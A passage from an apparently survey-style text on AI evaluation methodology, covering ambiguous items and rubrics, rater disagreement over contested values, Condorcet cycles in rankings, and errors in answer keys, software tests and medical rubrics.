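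$$\begin{pmatrix} O_{\text{pass}} \\ O_{\text{fail}} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & f \\ 0 & 1 & 1-f \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \theta_{\text{pass}} \\ \theta_{\text{fail}} \\ \theta_{\text{both}} \end{pmatrix},$$

or $O = F\theta$ for short. The full model includes a second matrix for careless mistakes.

Suppose that for one of the 40 disputed answers, 30% of physicians would accept only a pass, 30% only a fail, and 40% either. Physicians who would accept either tend to be cautious and choose "pass" a quarter of the time, so 40% of all physicians choose "pass" and the gold label is a fail. Suppose also that a model grader's response sets have the same distribution over repeated runs, but it chooses "pass" three quarters of the time when it would accept either. It then passes the answer in 60% of runs, so its majority vote contradicts the physicians' even though the distributions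 of response sets are identical.

Forced choices also hide how many raters would have accepted either mark. The same 40% could arise if 40% of physicians would accept only a pass and 60% only a fail. With response sets, the developer can compare the share of raters who find each mark reasonable. In the example, 70% of physicians find a pass reasonable and 70% find a fail reasonable. The shares are the same across the grader's runs, so the grader and physicians agree perfectly.

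In their published study, Guerdan and colleagues had nine commercial models repeatedly rate items from 11 real rating tasks, using both forced-choice and response-set formats. The models rated properties such as whether a summary is fluent or factually consistent. The researchers then selected the best grader by various measures of agreement with people, and tested each choice on deciding which outputs to block and estimating how many outputs have a given property. Graders selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

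Models differed widely in how they chose when forced to give one label. When a model marked a summary as not fluent, the chance that it would also have accepted "fluent" ranged from about 10% to 53% across models. Choosing a grader for that task by one forced-choice measure would lead to one whose estimate of the share of fluent summaries was off by 28 percentage points more than the best grader's.

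The human data in the experiment were partly simulated, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often a person who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one, and they varied that rate over the range they had observed in the models. When the assumed rate was below about 20% to 30%, the best forced-choice measure, which compares whole distributions of ratings instead of majority votes, did nearly as well as response sets. The 31% figure is therefore a worst case, and how often real evaluations come close to it depends on how people choose when they are in doubt.

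Guerdan and colleagues recommend removing the problem where possible by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option and telling raters when to use it. Where that isn't possible, they recommend collecting response sets. An evaluator who already has thousands of forced choices doesn't need to start again, since about 100 items rated in both formats were enough to estimate $F$ and recover most of the benefit. Response sets take raters more effort, and the method doesn't cover scores on a continuous scale.

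### Finding ambiguous items

A model can be unsure about a clear question because it is hard, so its uncertainty is an unreliable guide to which items are ambiguous. Inspecting only the items on which the tested model seems unsure is therefore a poor substitute for reading every item, though it is faster. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) distinguishes a task's ambiguity from a model's uncertainty for this reason. Whether a task is ambiguous depends on which solutions satisfy its stated requirements, not on which model attempts it.

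*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested how well measures of a model's uncertainty handle the difference. Its dataset has 539 sets of three matched questions. One version has a single correct answer, another has several valid answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and the third is ambiguous because it lacks the context needed to answer it. GPT-5 drafted the questions and people checked them all. The ambiguous versions needed the most editing, because GPT-5 struggled to write questions whose interpretations were all equally likely.

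The researchers then applied 16 measures of uncertainty to five models. They scored each measure by how well it ranked good answers above bad ones, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Every measure did worse when uncertainty came from other sources as well as missing knowledge. The models' stated confidence scored 0.61 on the clear questions, 0.26 on those with several valid answers, and 0.42 on a mixture of clear and ambiguous ones. The models looked more uncertain when a question had several valid answers and less uncertain when it lacked context. An evaluator who inspected only the items with high uncertainty would therefore check many harmless questions and miss many defective ones.

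Staliūnaitė and colleagues found the opposite, that uncertainty was slightly higher for ambiguous questions. The results probably differ because the two studies define ambiguity differently. AmbigQA's questions have several plausible answers, so they are closer to the second type in *Why Don't You Know?* than to the third. In both studies, uncertainty is a poor way to detect ambiguity. For one model on AmbigQA, the usual uncertainty measures ranked an ambiguous question above a clear one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Classifiers that used the model's internal activity reached 71% to 73%.

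Knowing that a question is ambiguous is still useful. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that uncertainty predicted errors well on clear questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones. They therefore built error predictors that account for ambiguity, for example by using a separate predictor for each kind of question. This improved the ranking of errors by more than 0.10, on the same scale from 0 to 1, for some uncertainty measures on standard datasets. It helped even on TriviaQA, a quiz dataset that was not designed to be ambiguous but has about 16% ambiguous questions. An evaluator who labels ambiguous items can likewise report results on them separately.

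### Measuring the ambiguity of a written rule

A rubric is a set of rules, and researchers have started to measure how ambiguous rules are. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, do this by having people apply a rule to concrete cases. Each rater $k$ answers two questions about a case: whether the rule permits it, and whether the rule prohibits it. The rater's judgment $x_k$ is 1 for "permits, doesn't prohibit", 0 for the reverse, and one half when the two answers don't fit together. With $\bar{x}$ as the average over $\ell$ raters, the disagreement on the case is

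$$d = 4\bar{x}(1-\bar{x}) = \underbrace{\frac{4}{\ell}\sum_{k=1}^{\ell} x_k(1-x_k)}_{\text{raters who are undecided}} + \underbrace{4s^2}_{\text{raters who differ}},$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the judgments across raters. The rule's ambiguity score is the average of $d$ over all the cases.

Suppose 30 physicians consider whether the health rubric permits the answer about the three-day headache. If 27 of them agree, $d$ is 0.36. If they are evenly divided, $d$ is 1, but it is also 1 if all 30 are undecided. The split in the formula distinguishes the last two cases. Undecided physicians probably need context or detail, but when confident physicians disagree, someone needs to choose between their readings.

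Dong and colleagues also simulated the raters with language models, which is much cheaper. On 20 university policies about free speech, the simulated scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with scores from human raters. That correlation is high enough for a first pass but too low to replace people. Asking a model directly to rate a policy's ambiguity worked less well. On policies written to sound clear but cause disagreement, or the reverse, the direct ratings were in nearly the opposite order to the simulated raters' scores. Graders can disagree about how to apply a rubric that sounds clear, so the developer should test it on borderline answers.

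The scores are comparable only between rules that the same raters judged on the same cases. They also reflect any disagreement about how a rule applies, including disagreement caused by the raters' values rather than the rule's wording.

According to Dong and colleagues, Clifford and colleagues (2026) found that different interpreters applying the same written principles agreed only 73% of the time. Clifford and colleagues concluded that principles can be evaluated only together with whoever interprets them. Likewise, a rubric can be evaluated only together with its grader, because a different grader may read it differently.

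Keeping a rubric phrase vague so that everyone on a committee can accept it may not win it broader support. Dong and colleagues found no sign in four online public discussions that more ambiguous statements won broader support across opposing groups. In a separate experiment on political statements, ambiguity mainly turned strong agreement into weak agreement. Neither result establishes cause and effect, and neither involved rubrics.

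### Does more detail help?

*Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) tested whether more detailed rules reduce ambiguity, using past moderation decisions on Reddit. A language model checked whether each decision followed from the written rules and whether the opposite decision could also be defended. The paper's *Ambiguity Index* is the share of cases in which both decisions were defensible. The model audited the same 37,286 decisions under three versions of one community's rules, from bare headlines to detailed guidelines. The index was 10.8 percentage points lower with the more specific text, while the share of defensible decisions stayed about the same. Because the decisions were identical, the difference must come from the wording and how the model read it.

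The same study shows how much ambiguity can affect an evaluation. Judged by agreement with human moderators, the moderation model scored 45.7% on F1, a measure that combines missed violations with false alarms. But the audit found that the rules could support 92.3% of the model's decisions, including about 80% of those counted as missed violations.

These figures probably overstate the model's performance. A single language model judged which decisions were defensible, and it counted any decision the rules could plausibly support, even if it wasn't the best one. The comparison still shows that when two decisions are permissible, the gold label can record only one of them, so the other is scored as an error.

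### Choosing a remedy

Rewriting is the natural remedy when the evaluator can change the wording. It takes little effort and improves every later result. Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite a finding by Huang and colleagues that rewriting underspecified TriviaQA questions improved models' accuracy. The models had not changed, so some of their earlier errors were due to faults in the questions. After rewriting a rubric, the developer still has to check that the grader follows the new wording.

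*Accepting several answers* suits questions that have more than one correct answer, like the one about rocks. Guerdan and colleagues (2024) replace the gold label with a *valid response set*, which contains every response that is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation. In their simulations, scoring against a single gold label underestimated performance, and the underestimate grew with the share of indeterminate items.

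Working out the full set of valid answers for every item takes a lot of work, but an evaluator can bound the score with partial knowledge. Suppose a model's yes-or-no answers match the gold label on 80 of 100 items, and the evaluator estimates from a spot check that both answers are valid on 20 of the items. If the other labels are right, the true score could be anywhere from 80% to 100%, depending on how many of the 20 mismatches fall on those items. If the evaluator can identify the 20 items and finds 12 of the mismatches among them, the score is 92%. In practice, the evaluator might flag the items on which raters disagree most. Disagreement is an imperfect guide to which items have two valid answers, so the result is still a range, but a narrower one.

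Accepting every reasonable reading always favours the system. With the health rubric, this would pass all 40 disputed answers and give a score of 84%, so the developer would have adopted the lenient reading without deciding to. This is harmless for a quiz question, but less so when a user needs one particular meaning.

*Letting the system ask* works when the user's question is unclear and the user could supply what is missing. For example, an assistant might ask "Are you pregnant?" before discussing a drug, as a good pharmacist would. The evaluation then needs a second turn, with a real or simulated user who has the missing fact. It also needs clear questions alongside the unclear ones. *Why Don't You Know?* counts a request for clarification as the only correct response to its ambiguous questions, and any definite answer as wrong even if it happens to be right. A system that always asked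 for clarification would score 100% on those questions, and only the matched clear versions would show that it asks when it doesn't need to.

*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* notes that asking a clarifying question can improve a model's solutions even to unambiguous problems, so improvement after asking doesn't prove that the original prompt was ambiguous. Asking also doesn't resolve ambiguity in the rubric, because the model being evaluated never sees it.

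*Reporting a score per reading* is the remedy when nobody has the authority to choose one reading, or when people who use the result want different things. A hospital that refers patients early may care about the 74%, and a telephone service that handles minor complaints may care about the 84%. Each unclear phrase makes the result more complicated, so it makes sense to first rewrite what can be rewritten and report separate scores only for the readings that remain.

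Dong and colleagues describe *Judgment Sieve*, a 2023 study by Chen and Zhang of groups who rate items together. Uncertainty and disagreement both fell when raters got more context on items where individuals were uncertain and deliberated on items where they disagreed with one another. Using only one remedy for all items tended to reduce one problem but worsen the other.

### Users who write unclear questions

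Real users often ask unclear questions, so an evaluator who clarifies every question may remove something worth testing. AmbigQA found that over half of natural search queries were ambiguous. Suppose half of the 400 health questions were unclear, and the assistant passed 90% of the clear ones and 78% of the unclear ones. The overall score would still be 84%. If the developer rewrote the unclear questions and the assistant then did as well on them as on the rest, the score would rise to 90%, but users would be no better off.

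The objection is right about questions but much weaker about rubrics. When a user's question is unclear, that is part of the task, and rewriting it changes which kind of questions the score describes. An unclear rubric is a fault in the measurement and benefits no user. The developer can keep the user's words and still state clearly what a good response would be. For the question about the drug, the rubric could pass an answer that asks about pregnancy or gives advice for both cases, and fail one that assumes the user isn't pregnant.

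The remaining unclear questions result from mistakes in writing the test, such as a reference to "the patient above" when the developer has deleted the patient's details. Users would not send such a question, so the developer can repair or drop it without losing anything. If the developer is unsure whether users would write that way, keeping both the original and the repaired version lets them measure how much worse the assistant does without the missing information.

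O'Herlihy and Català also defend some ambiguity in rules. Reddit keeps its rules general so that moderators can handle situations nobody foresaw, and very specific rules can create loopholes. These are good reasons for general rules on a platform that receives new kinds of posts every day, but they apply less to an evaluation of 400 answers that the developer can already read. A rubric that will grade future versions of the assistant falls in between. The developer could keep the rule general and add decided examples, such as the three-day headache, as borderline cases come up.

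Guerdan and colleagues doubt that evaluators can remove all ambiguous items from tasks such as judging whether a comment is harmful, because many people regard the judgment itself as subjective. Clearer wording has limits in medicine too, since missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained very little of the physicians' disagreement in the HealthBench data.

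## Contested values: when people disagree about what is good

Suppose the developer settles the wording of the rubric, keeps the lenient reading of "where needed", and checks that every rater understands it the same way. The score is still 84%, but 20 of the 336 passes remain in dispute. In each, a user wants to stop a treatment their doctor has advised them to continue. The assistant describes the likely effects, explains how people usually come off the drug, and leaves the decision to the user. The rubric requires the benefits of an answer to outweigh its risks. Raters agree that these answers are accurate and roughly agree on how many users would come to harm, but 60% of raters find the answers acceptable and 40% don't.

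### A test for contested values

A disagreement is about values if it remains among careful people who agree on the relevant facts and read the rubric the same way. Suppose some of the 40% object because they expect half of users to stop taking a drug they need, while other raters expect one in a hundred to. A study of users could settle that disagreement about facts. But a rater who would still object at one in a hundred, because they think an assistant should never help people act against a doctor's advice, disagrees about values with a rater who puts the user's choice first.

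People never have all the same facts, so an evaluator can only approximate the test. They can give every rater the same briefing, ask for reasons, and repeat the question some weeks later, because people are inconsistent. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Two people with identical views could disagree about as often on such tasks.

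Disagreement between people differs from one person's moral uncertainty, which Bradley and Drechsler call ethical uncertainty. A 60 to 40 split in favor of "pass" could come from raters who are all sure of their view, or from raters who are all torn and would each choose "pass" on six days out of ten. More time to think, or an "unsure" option, would help the torn raters but do little for those who are sure.

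### What more raters can and cannot settle

If the majority decides, all 20 answers pass and the score is 84%. By the minority's standard they all fail, and the score is $316/400$, or 79%, which is below the claimed 80%.

Hiring more raters gives a better estimate of the split. With 10 raters, the standard error of the 60% is about 15 percentage points, and with 1,000 it is about 1.5. More raters also make the majority's verdict more consistent. A random panel of three would fail one of these answers 35% of the time, compared with about 2% for a panel of 101. But a larger panel gives the developer no reason to prefer the view of the 60% to that of the 40%.

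The verdict also depends on who the raters are. Suppose half are patients and half are physicians, and 80% of the patients but 40% of the physicians accept the frank answers. Together they produce the 60 to 40 split in favor. A pool of physicians alone would reject the answers by 60 to 40, and the majority score would be 79%, however many physicians the developer recruited.

### How much real disagreement is about values

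Few datasets allow the full test, but several show how much ratings depend on the rater. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked a varied group of people to judge the safety of conversations in which a user had tried to provoke a chatbot. For one part of the dataset, they recruited 123 people in the US, aiming for a balance of age and ethnic groups, and removed 19 for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 each rated all 350 conversations on 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. A single "yes" made that rater's overall rating of the conversation "unsafe". Just over 60% of the 36,400 overall ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". Agreement was low, and *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) puts it at 0.24 on a scale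 where 1 is perfect agreement.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed the DICES ratings by demographic group. In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot answers cheerfully that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. The 34-point gap has a standard error of about 14 points, and the researchers picked the conversation as an illustration, so it is a poor guide to the typical gap. Across 1,340 conversations and 252 raters, race by itself had no clear effect in a statistical model that held other characteristics constant, but age and some combinations of race and gender did. For example, East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe,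 while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem.

These ratings clearly depend on who gives them, but differences in values may not be the reason. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from rater error, poor task design and faulty items.

Research on preference data has gone further in identifying the causes of disagreement. These data record which of two replies people prefer, and developers use them to train and test models. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs of replies with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. After setting aside pairs on which annotators had only slight preferences, the researchers found that annotators disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs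 and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. They read samples of these disagreements and labelled the causes, often more than one per pair. The table shows the main causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the reply | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| A request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
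| A refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Errors therefore played no part in about 86% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 76% of those in HelpSteer2. Not all of the rest were about values, since about a fifth involved ambiguous requests. Preferences about length count as contested values, because two people can agree on everything else and still want different amounts of detail, but less is at stake than in the frank health answers. Disputes over safety refusals most closely resemble those answers, and their share depended heavily on the dataset. The labels are also uncertain, because the researchers agreed only moderately on what caused the disagreements.

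Newer studies have found group differences that are statistically clear but modest. In *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), 637 raters from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity judged 1,000 AI-generated images alongside their prompts. A woman gave a higher harm score than a man with probability 0.55, and a Black rater gave a higher one than a White rater with probability 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The researchers favoured images that had divided earlier raters, so people would probably disagree less about an ordinary set.

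People within a group also disagree. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany on replies to gender-related prompts. Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did, but agreement within each group was only 0.38 on a scale like the one above. Earlier work cited in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a rater's moral values or rating habits predict safety labels better than broad demographic categories. Data on values and habits are harder to collect, so researchers often use demographics as a substitute.

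In the HealthBench data, Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variance in marks, so a general tendency to be strict or lenient hardly mattered. Disagreement about a value that matters only in certain cases, such as a patient's right to refuse treatment, would not show up in that figure. It would be part of the 81.8% that neither the physician nor the criterion explained, mixed with error and chance.

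### When the majority has no ranking

Suppose the raters compare three assistants, A, B and C, and split into three equal groups. One group ranks them ABC, another BCA and the third CAB.

- A beats B, because the ABC and CAB groups prefer it.
- B beats C, because the ABC and BCA groups prefer it.
- C beats A, because the BCA and CAB groups prefer it.

Every rater has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences go round in a circle, known as a *Condorcet cycle*. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) works through the same case by writing 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and averaging over the groups:

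| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | +1/3 | −1/3 |
| **B** | −1/3 | – | +1/3 |
| **C** | +1/3 | −1/3 | – |

Each entry is the margin by which the row's assistant beats the column's. Each assistant wins one contest and loses one by the same margin. No set of scores can reproduce these results, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. More raters in the same proportions would confirm the cycle. The cycle persists even if the groups are unequal in size, as long as each contains less than half of the raters.

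Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that a single score per response can represent the majority's preferences if and only if there is no such cycle. If three raters ranked three options at random, 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6%, would form a cycle. But Liu and colleagues also proved that, with at least three raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Their proof assumes that people build their rankings partly at random, with better responses more likely to come first. Real opinions may be more orderly, and a cycle among the weakest of 50 systems need not affect the choice of the best.

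Cycles do occur in AI benchmarks when evaluators treat measures of quality as voters. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the formal logic questions in MMLU. Accuracy ranks GPT-4 first, then Qwen1.5, then GPT-3.5. Speed gives the order Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and brevity gives GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5, which is the same pattern as A, B and C. The researchers found a cycle in 51 of 57 subjects, although they searched many combinations of models and measures to find them. People who value accuracy, speed and brevity differently could disagree in the same way.

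Averaging the ranks avoids cycles, but it produces a three-way tie in the example, and in general it makes the result depend on which systems are compared. On world history questions, adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already in the comparison, moved Claude-3-Opus from two places above GPT-3.5 to one place below it. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it worsened only Claude-3-Opus's rank for speed. Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

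Both problems are instances of a theorem the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent overall ranking while meeting three conditions. The rule must follow any unanimous preference, rank any two options based only on how people rank those two, and not always follow the same person.

The theorem covers every possible set of rankings, and real ones may be more orderly. Majority voting gives a consistent ranking, apart from ties, if preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that the options can be arranged on one line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and in 1,426 the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. With three options, the condition is that at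 least one is nobody's last choice. If raters see three health assistants as ranging from cautious to frank, and nobody puts the middle one last, the developer can use the majority's ranking. The cycle doesn't meet this condition, because each assistant is last for one group.

### Six ways to respond

Each response to contested values rests on a different assumption about whose judgment should count.

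| Response | Health assistant's score | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 84% | The pool contains the right people, and more than half is enough |
| Average | 82% | One rater's pass can make up for another's fail |
| Results by group or standard | 84% and 79% | Readers can decide which result applies to them |
| Chosen jury | 84% or 79%, depending on its members | The evaluator can justify who sits on it |
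| Deliberation | Depends on what the group agrees | People change their minds for good reasons |
| Decision by an accountable body | 84% or 79%, with reasons | The body has the authority to decide for others |

**Majority vote** is simple and gives every rater an equal say. It works well when most of the disagreement comes from careless errors, which tend to cancel out. The main objection is that a minority can lose every time, even when it has the most at stake. If the people who object to the frank answers include most of those who have been harmed by stopping treatment, a majority vote ignores a good reason to listen to them.

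**An average** reflects the size of the minority. Each of the 20 contested answers counts as 0.6 of a pass, so the score is $(316+12)/400$, or 82%. This suits a developer who wants to know how satisfied a randomly chosen rater would be. But 82% is not the score under anyone's standard, and very different systems can get the same score. An assistant with no contested answers and eight more that everyone rejects would also score 82%.

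**Reporting results by group or standard** shows readers disagreement that a single figure would hide. This is most useful when a group has relevant knowledge or is the target of the content. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, so following the outsiders' ratings would have removed material that members considered harmless. But group results can still hide disagreement within a group. Reporting 84% for patients and 79% for physicians, for example, would not show that 20% of patients and 40% of physicians disagree with their own group's majority. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) makes the same criticism of comparing only insiders with outsiders.

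The health developer can avoid this by reporting a separate score for each standard, one that puts the user's choice first and one that puts following medical advice first. Someone still has to decide which standards deserve a score. Readers who need a yes or no, such as a hospital choosing whether to use the assistant, have to settle the disagreement for themselves.

**A chosen jury** makes the selection of raters explicit. In *jury learning*, a method by Gordon and colleagues that Xu and Jurgens describe, a model learns to predict how individual annotators would vote, and the evaluator chooses the make-up of the jury whose votes it predicts. A developer could give more seats to people with long-term illnesses because they will bear the consequences. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, recommend choosing annotators as a survey researcher would, by defining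 the target population and setting quotas. They cite Chalkidis's finding that developers of major models almost stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022, so outsiders don't know whose judgments those models depend on.

The choice of jury can largely determine the result. In the invented pool of patients and physicians, a jury that is three-quarters physicians would split evenly on the frank answers, and one with a larger share of physicians would have a majority for failing them. Predicting votes with a model adds another risk, because the predictions may not match how people would have voted.

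**Deliberation** can change the disagreement itself. Raters may discover that they were assuming different facts, or find a condition they all accept. They might agree, for example, to pass a frank answer if it states the risks of stopping and urges the user to tell their doctor. Language models may be able to help. Xu and colleagues describe work by Tessler and colleagues in which a model combined participants' written views into group statements and helped small groups find common ground on divisive political issues. But people may also give way because they are tired or outnumbered, and a small group's agreement doesn't bind people who didn't take part. If the group remains split, the developer needs another rule.

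**A decision by an accountable body** suits an evaluation that must give one answer and needs someone to take responsibility for it. A regulator or a hospital's ethics committee could decide that frank answers are acceptable, publish its reasons, and change the decision after complaints. The developer is badly placed to make this decision because its own claim holds at 84% and fails at 79%.

The strongest objection to a single standard is that readers can't tell whose values it reflects. Once a committee's ruling is part of the rubric, a reader sees only "84% acceptable". Ali and colleagues make this criticism of training methods that fix principles in advance, which they say can impose a narrow set of values. Model graders can also hide a standard. Zhang and colleagues found that these graders consistently picked a winner even when people disagreed, and so penalised systems that refused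 an unsafe request or asked for clarification. Xu and colleagues recommend a partial solution used by courts, which treat the majority's ruling as binding but also record the dissent. The developer could likewise publish the committee's decision alongside the score under the standard the committee rejected.

### Could plural scoring weaken safety?

Giving weight to several views could undermine minimum standards. If safety is only one opinion among many, an answer that recommends twice the safe dose earns partial credit whenever some raters like it. DICES gives this worry some support. Aroyo and colleagues compared the crowd's majority verdict with that of an in-house safety expert, whose label five other experts had checked. In 30% of the 350 conversations (about 105), the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", while the reverse happened in only 4%. But the experts belonged to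 the team that writes the company's guidelines, so some of the gap may reflect company policy rather than dangers the crowd missed.

Ali and colleagues found evidence in the other direction. They trained seven models on toxicity ratings and handled disagreement in five ways. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, averaging by 0.229, majority vote by 0.158, and using only the replies on which all raters agreed by 0.039. In this experiment, including minority views made the models safer. The comparison is imperfect because discarding ratings also leaves less training data, and a model graded the results. The experiment also concerns training, so it supports keeping individual ratings more than it supports any particular way of scoring an evaluation.

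An evaluator who keeps the individual ratings can also set a stricter rule than majority vote. If an answer fails when at least a third of raters object, all 20 frank answers fail and the score is 79%. Choosing a third instead of a half is a value judgment, but the developer can state it openly.

The developer can also separate a minimum standard from the contested part of the rubric. An answer that gives a dangerous dose or a false account of the risks would fail however many raters liked it, and plural scoring would apply only to answers that met the minimum. Someone still has to set that minimum, though people may agree more easily on extreme cases than on borderline ones. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad replies and split on those in between. This result is partly due to the method, because the researchers measured a reply's quality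 from the same physicians' marks, but a weaker pattern remained when they left each case's own marks out of the measure.

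## Weak scoring: when the grade is wrong

A minimum standard protects users only if the grader applies it. Suppose the developer has settled the rubric's wording and the standard behind it, but the grader passes 95% of the acceptable answers and fails only 60% of the unacceptable ones. If 320 of the 400 answers are acceptable, the grades are:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
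| Acceptable answers | 304 | 16 | 320 |
| Unacceptable answers | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Total | 336 | 64 | 400 |

The 336 passes give the usual score of 84%, but 80% of the answers are actually correct. The grader marks 48 answers wrongly, yet the score is only 16 answers too high because the wrong passes and wrong fails partly cancel out.

### Wrong answer keys

An answer key can also be wrong, and the same errors recur on every run. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with a solution from the expert who contributed it. The initial grading marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems it had solved. When consulted again, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected ones in every case. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

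Wrong answer keys can hide much of what a model can do. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit six physics benchmarks. On the three that draw on public exercises and exams, the physicists examined 152 supposed errors and blamed the model for only four. The rest came from wrong keys, flawed questions or graders that rejected correct answers. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% on CMT-Benchmark, a set of condensed matter problems, and from 47.3% to 78.7% on HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam.

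The first of these comparisons is cleaner because the auditors kept 49 of the 50 questions and repaired 29 of them, while the corrected HLE-Physics score covers only 116 of the original 202. If the model had missed every question the auditors left out, dropping those questions would by itself have raised its score to 82%. On four of the six benchmarks, the auditors also checked only questions where the original grading had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol wrong. Such an audit can find correct answers marked wrong, but not wrong answers marked correct, so it can only raise the score.

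*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical exam questions, reduced this problem by auditing some questions that all twelve of its models had answered in line with the key. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, saw neither the models' answers nor which group a question came from. A second reviewer, told to defend the key, then checked every objection. Objections to 125 of the 612 questions survived. Removing those questions raised each model's accuracy by two to three points and left the ranking almost unchanged. Both reviewers were models, so they may have made some of the same mistakes as the models being tested.

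Errors in an answer key can last for years. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that developers rarely revisit a benchmark's labels after release, and that later benchmarks copy those labels, errors included. The errors matter most when systems are nearly equal. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) found the leading systems within a point of one another on a test of choosing a word's correct meaning in context, so the few percent of labels that were wrong could decide the systems' ranking.

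### Checks that pass bad work and fail good work

A program that checks answers is consistent, but it tests only what its author thought of. SWE-bench runs software tests on each proposed fix, or patch. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 251 patches from an early system, which found that 12.75% were incorrect yet passed. It also cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, in which an average of 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes two causes. The tests may never run the code that a patch affects, or they may accept behaviour that is only superficially right.

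*SWE-ABS* introduced stronger tests, which rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, or about 20%, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). But stronger tests can also reject correct patches. Before counting, *SWE-ABS* inspected all 500 tasks, found 53 where the new tests required a detail specific to the reference solution, and revised or removed those tests. The share of patches that are actually wrong may still differ from 20%.

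Running a test on one correct solution reveals little about whether it will accept others. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang et al., 2026) evaluated tests that models wrote for 619 programming tasks. With the best set-up, 59% of the test suites correctly failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference fix. Only 9% also accepted the other correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones.

Rubrics have the same weakness, which is especially worrying in medicine. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) added a single error to copies of answers to health questions, then scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. The errors were of 13 kinds, including wrong doses, missed drug interactions and invented studies. On HealthBench, the original outscored the altered copy with probability 0.599, counting ties as half, where chance is 0.5. The result was close to chance on HealthBench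 Professional, which has about two criteria per question instead of eleven. On both benchmarks and a third, the most common result was a tie.

Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error could change a diagnosis or a patient's care. They agreed strongly about wrong doses, which were among the errors the rubrics were worst at detecting. Changing the grader model did not solve the problem, because a grader can apply every criterion correctly and still miss a dangerous dose if no criterion mentions the dose. Question-specific criteria did better than general ones (0.61 against 0.54), but nobody can list in advance every fact an answer might get wrong.

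Farrow and colleagues tried two partial remedies. Adding a criterion for each kind of error caught 91% of invented evidence and 62% of wrong treatments, but it also flagged real studies as invented. The second remedy checked each claim in an answer against search results. On 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally, it caught roughly 78% of the planted errors. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, but nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may have been right. Because the errors were planted, the study measures how well rubrics detect mistakes, not how often models make them.

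### Biased and inconsistent graders

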